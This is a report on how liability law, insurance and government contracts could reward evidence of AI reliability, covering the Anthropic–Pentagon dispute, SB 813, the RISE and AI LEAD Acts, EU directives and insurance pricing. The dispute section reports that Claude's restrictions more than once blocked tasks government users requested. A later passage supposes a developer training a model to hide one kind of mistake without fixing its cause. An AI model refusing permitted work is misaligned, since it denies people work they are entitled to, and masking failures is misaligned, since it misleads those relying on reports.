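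Anthropic defended the limit on autonomous warfare largely on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company's argument about surveillance went beyond reliability. It feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but also that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

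On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times what the defence agreement could bring in each year. The government's power therefore came mostly from its influence over other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

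Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that this designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

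On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

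The department had a serious argument about reliability too. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. For a military, a system that refuses a lawful order during an operation has failed. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the department can't accept such uncertainty from a supplier it depends on. But the California court found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used the model.

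The dispute weakens the assumption that a government will use its purchasing power to demand more caution. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. When a buyer favors suppliers that accept any use, a supplier that admits its product is not ready can lose the sale to one that keeps quiet.

A milestone contract could have narrowed the disagreement over weapons. The department and Anthropic could have agreed on a maximum rate of wrong targets, had an independent team test Claude in simulated battles, and allowed wider use only if it passed. They would still have had to agree on what that rate should be and whether the simulations were realistic. A test could not have settled the disagreement over surveillance, because Anthropic objected to some surveillance even if Claude did exactly what the user intended.

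## Liability and insurance tied to demonstrated reliability

A milestone contract protects the agency that signs it, but other people harmed by an AI system usually have no contract with its developer. They depend on liability law, which decides who pays for an accident. Developers have a financial reason to produce evidence of reliability if it reduces the damages they pay or their insurance premiums.

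### One accident under three rules

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The system approves a combination it should have flagged, the pharmacist relies on it, and a patient suffers injuries valued at $2 million. The system makes five such mistakes a year. A second check, which the developer left out, would have prevented four of them, including this one.

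Under negligence, the patient has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, which here is $8 million a year. Leaving out the second check is careless if it costs $300,000 a year, and the developer has to pay, but if it costs $10 million, leaving it out is reasonable and the developer owes nothing. Test records can help the developer by showing that it searched for such mistakes and fixed them, or help the patient by showing that it knew about them and released the system anyway.

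Under strict liability, the developer pays for injuries no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Good test results don't excuse the developer, though they may help it show that something else caused the injury. The developer would owe $10 million a year without the second check and $2 million with it, so it would again buy the check at $300,000 and refuse it at $10 million. But it would also pay for the injuries that still happened, and the court wouldn't have to work out what the check costs.

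Product liability concerns defects, and in much of the United States a patient who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A rival system that catches the same combination at a similar price would be strong evidence of such an alternative. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide.

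California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to a California Legislature analysis, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so the developer could blame the pharmacist.

### Four ways to reward the evidence

A safe harbour would free the developer from liability if it had met a stated standard, such as passing an audit.

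A presumption only changes who has to prove what, but that can decide whether a case is worth bringing. Suppose the patient has a 50% chance of winning $2 million and the case costs $400,000. The claim is worth $1 million on average, so suing makes sense. If a presumption that the developer took care cuts the chance to 15%, the claim is worth only $300,000 on average and the patient gives up. A presumption against the developer might raise the chance to 80%, and the developer would probably settle.

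The Price-Anderson Act has capped the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents since 1957. In return, reactor operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds their coverage, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar cap for audited AI developers would preserve their reason to prevent accidents, but they would have no financial reason to make an accident less severe if the damages would still exceed the cap.

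A lower insurance premium does not reduce the damages an injured patient can claim. The developer pays less because it has shown that claims are less likely.

How well a safe harbour works depends on its standard. In the small model of safety spending, an accident would do $100 billion of damage and has a 1% probability if the firm spends nothing on safety. Suppose the firm's only losses come from court judgments, and it has no liability if it spends a required amount on verified safety measures.

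| Spending the safe harbour requires | Firm that bears a tenth of the loss: spending | Expected loss to everyone | Firm that bears the whole loss: spending | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $35 million | $500 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $670 million | $20 million | $670 million |
| $80 million | $80 million | $202 million | $80 million | $202 million |
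| $90 million | $35 million | $500 million | $90 million | $165 million |

Without a safe harbour, the firm that bears a tenth of the loss spends $35 million on safety and expects to pay $50 million in damages. It would therefore spend up to $85 million on safety if doing so removed its liability. If the safe harbour requires $80 million of safety spending, the firm more than doubles what it spends. If it requires $90 million, the firm ignores the offer, and if the standard is weak, the firm becomes less careful than before. The fully accountable firm becomes less careful under all three standards. When a firm qualifies for the safe harbour, victims also lose the damages it would have paid.

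### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813 now governs the designation of AI verifiers, but an earlier version would have limited liability for injuries caused by certified AI systems. As Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote it in March 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The bill's stated reasoning was that a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage both investment and greater care.

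The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity". It describes a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to investigate a certified system, since knowing about a danger could make their conduct look intentional. Certifiers would compete for clients, which might push them to lower their standards. The worst penalty for a bad certifier would be losing its designation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

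Academics and civil society experts supporting the bill argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. The safe harbour also gave developers a reason to volunteer. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take good standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights when a certifier's standards were poor. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because terms such as "heightened care" had no objective definition.

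McNerney then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with contrary evidence. Companies that only used the system lost their protection. The committee approved this version by 10 votes to none in April 2025, but the Appropriations Committee held the bill in May, as LegiScan records. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that the next version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

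By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. BillSponsor's summary of the new version, *California Senate Bill 813*, lists no protection from liability. The Senate floor analysis from that month gives no reason for the change, but the earlier criticism and the bill's failure in 2025 probably explain it. The analysis also quotes a complaint from the trade group TechNet that the bill now "lacks clear incentives".

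A July amendment restored a weaker reward. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among the changes made in response to stakeholders, and the signed law, which GovBuddy reproduces, keeps it. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

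The patient in the example can therefore still sue the developer of an audited system. Courts could probably have considered an audit without the new clause, so the clause may mainly reduce disputes over whether to admit one. It also covers audits with bad results, so the patient could use one that found serious problems. If a good audit cut the patient's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, it would save the developer $200,000 per claim on average. Those savings might cover the cost of an audit if the developer expected many claims, but they are far less than the original bill offered.

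BSA (the Business Software Alliance), a software trade group, warned in August 2026 that even this version of the bill could favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. The danger is greater with a full safe harbour, because a developer that has met the official standard gains no further protection by using a better test. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection for auditing and safety research, which would depend on auditors following best practice and is meant to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

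### Two federal bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in June 2025 to protect developers whose systems are used by licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and pharmacists. The developer in the pharmacy example would be immune from liability if, before release, it had published a model card describing the system's training data, test results and limitations; the instructions that shape the system's behaviour; and clear documentation for professionals of the system's known failures. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

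The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline and the omission caused a later injury, it would lose its immunity for that injury. The bill would not protect reckless or fraudulent developers.

The bill sets no minimum level of reliability. A developer that reported that its system made a dangerous error in one in ten prescriptions could qualify, although few pharmacies would buy the system. The patient could still sue the pharmacist, who would have good reason to read the documentation but could not redesign the model.

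The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make it easier to sue AI developers. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* lists four grounds: negligent design, negligent instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. For a design claim, a plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible when the developer sold the system. According to PolicyRisk's *S2937*, violating a safety law would count as a defect, and in some incidents a jury could infer a defect from the accident itself.

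The pharmacy chain would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also void contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* points out that the bill would apply to harm that happened before its enactment, which raises questions of fairness. Retroactive liability also can't improve the safety of systems that developers have already retired.

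Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act has left committee. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors for the bill. The AI LEAD Act gained co-sponsors in March 2026, but BillTrack50 still lists its referral to committee as the last action. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Europe's presumptions against the producer

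The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive mainly puts companies that lack evidence of reliability at a disadvantage. Courts must presume a defect if the producer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. They must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions.

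In the pharmacy case, a European developer with complete test records could use them to try to show that its system was as safe as people were entitled to expect. If it refused to hand them over, it would start the case at a disadvantage. A developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. Because the standard is what anyone could have known, a developer gains nothing by testing too little to find the defect.

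The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, and companies can't claim under it. It also drops the old option for countries to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence easier to prove, for instance when a company's AI system wrongly rejected a job applicant. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims in such cases still depend on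 national negligence law, which differs from country to country.

| Measure | How evidence of reliability counts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case | Signed September 9, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| United States, RISE Act | Published documentation protects the developer when a professional uses the system | In a Senate committee |
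| United States, AI LEAD Act | A breach of a safety law counts as a defect | In a Senate committee |
| EU, revised Product Liability Directive | Unsafe products and withheld evidence create presumptions of a defect | National laws due by December 9, 2026; covers products marketed after that date |
| EU, AI Liability Directive | Presumptions would have helped victims prove negligence | Withdrawn in 2025 |

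An EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a country misses the December deadline, its courts will have to apply existing national law and interpret it as closely to the directive as that law's wording allows.

### Damage that no company can pay

All these rules assume that the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion causes an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. If courts could turn its whole value into cash, victims would receive

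$800 billion / $5 trillion = 16%

of their losses. With the same p0 and k as before, the developer would spend $345 million on safety if it bore the whole loss, but spends only $254 million because it bears 16%. That difference of $91 million raises the expected loss to everyone from $50 million to about $313 million.

Victims would receive at most 16%, because much of a developer's market value comes from expected future sales, which a disaster could destroy. If the company's value fell by three quarters before the courts collected anything, victims would receive 4%. A developer that anticipated this would spend $184 million on safety, and the expected loss would rise to $1.25 billion.

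Once the damage exceeds $800 billion, further damage costs the owners nothing. An emergency shutdown system that limited the damage to $1 trillion instead of $5 trillion would save the public $4 trillion, but the company would go bankrupt either way.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After a smaller accident that could have been much worse, courts would charge the developer for the catastrophic risk while it can still pay. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages based on the harm it had risked for which courts could not have collected damages. Weil would also apply strict liability to the training and use of advanced AI systems.

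Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $500 million. Courts could collect at most 16% of that, or $80 million on average, which leaves $420 million. Suppose the system also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. The punitive damages should then be

$420 million / 0.1 = $4.2 billion.

An $800 billion company can pay that, so its expected payments would be the full $500 million. A precaution that halved both risks would reduce them by $250 million.

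The award depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the correct award would be $420 million, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the award would be $42 billion. Juries would have to choose between experts whose estimates differed by this much. An advantage of Weil's approach is that the court makes its estimate after seeing an actual failure, whereas a corrective tax needs an estimate in advance.

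A developer could also reduce its payments by preventing near misses without making a disaster less likely. For example, it might train the model to avoid one embarrassing kind of mistake without fixing the cause. Weil would therefore make the award larger when precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The scheme would still not address a disaster that came without warning.

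American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil would remove. The Supreme Court has said that few awards more than nine times the victim's compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and it has barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, Weil's proposed award would be 420 times the compensation. A legislature could authorise such awards, but the Court might still strike them down.

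### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. This would help most with small companies. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets plans to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $3 million precaution would halve that risk. Without insurance, the start-up can lose only its $50 million, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by just $250,000 and it has no financial reason to take it. If it must insure against the full $1 billion, the same precaution reduces the insurer's expected claims by $5 million. An insurer that can verify the precaution could cut the premium by more than $3 million, and the start-up would then save money by taking it.

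But if the insurer can't tell whether the start-up took the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the incentive disappears. Too high a requirement would also keep smaller developers out of the market, and insurers that refused to cover a new kind of model could in effect ban it. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous models, but insurers would make that decision on commercial grounds.

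Commercial insurance couldn't fully cover the largest disasters. Trout thought insurers could cover roughly $20 billion, which is 0.4% of the cost of a $5 trillion disaster. Punitive damages could close some of the gap, but states such as California and New York generally don't allow companies to insure against such damages, so lawmakers would have to change that rule before insurers would price the risk.

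### From an audit to a premium

An insurer sets a premium by estimating a customer's claims and adding its own costs and profit. Suppose it covers companies that use AI agents, and the average claim is $20 million. It believes that 80% of applicants are careful, with a 1% chance of a claim each year, and 20% are careless, with a 6% chance, but it can't tell them apart. A strict audit and a lenient one would both pass 90% of careful companies, but the strict audit would pass 20% of careless companies and the lenient one 50%. Costs and profit make up 35% of the premium.

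| What the insurer knows | Chance that the company is careless | Expected claims per year | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 20% | $400,000 | $615,000 |
| Passed the strict audit | 5% | $253,000 | $389,000 |
| Failed the strict audit | 67% | $867,000 | $1,333,000 |
| Passed the lenient audit | 12% | $322,000 | $495,000 |

Passing the strict audit saves a company about $227,000 a year, and passing the lenient one saves $120,000. Careful companies therefore have a reason to choose the stricter auditor, unlike developers that pay for an audit only to satisfy a law. The discount is large enough to influence an ordinary business but trivial for a frontier developer. Insurers can also require particular safeguards and make the customer pay the first part of each loss, so that the customer still has a financial reason to prevent losses.

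Insurers have little history of AI claims on which to base an estimate of 1% or 6%. Tomei and colleagues also point out that opaque models are hard to assess and that many companies build on the same few models. If 1,000 insured companies had unrelated accidents at an average rate of 2% a year, the insurer would pay about 20 claims a year, totaling $400 million. If they all used one model and an update made it fail everywhere at once, the insurer would owe $20 billion.

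Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could spread such losses. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. However, the bonds often pay out when a measurement, such as the length of an outage, crosses a threshold, so the payout may not match what customers lost.

### Exclusions and specialised cover

Many businesses have assumed that their ordinary policies cover accidents involving AI, but some insurers are now excluding them. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley had already drawn up a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. An exclusion makes the customer bear the risk, which could encourage care. But it also means that no insurer inspects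 the system, and a small company may have no money to pay victims.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, which assesses AI models, launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when a model performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. AIUC also ties cover to an assessment, and its standard for AI agents includes quarterly tests. These products come closest to insurance priced on demonstrated reliability, but they suit measurable faults in business software better than catastrophes.

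Frontier developers have found insurance harder to get. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for newer AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 0.01% of a $5 trillion disaster.

Brundage and colleagues want governments that buy from frontier AI developers to require those developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This requirement could create demand for AI insurance without making it compulsory for everyone.

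### Whether insurance prevents accidents

The best evidence for this approach comes from underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Michigan used to pay for clean-ups from a public fund that charged owners regardless of their tanks' condition. The state then ended the fund's cover and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for leak-prone tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks.

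Car insurance has sometimes had the opposite effect. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that increases in the share of insured drivers led to more traffic deaths, presumably because drivers who no longer faced the full cost of an accident took less care. Laws that reduced drivers' liability also led to more deaths.

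Tomei and colleagues offer commercial property as an encouraging example. When premiums rose, some owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. These owners responded to price, but there is no comparison group to show how many losses the improvements prevented. Tomei and colleagues also argue that cyber insurance encourages companies to protect themselves. But *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that cyber insurance had so far done little to improve companies' security.

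AI insurance today resembles cyber insurance more than tank insurance. An insurer can easily check a tank's age and construction, which are good predictors of whether it will leak. Nobody yet knows which audit findings predict claims against an AI developer, and insurers can learn this only by covering many companies, inspecting them and recording what goes wrong. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies collect less of this information.
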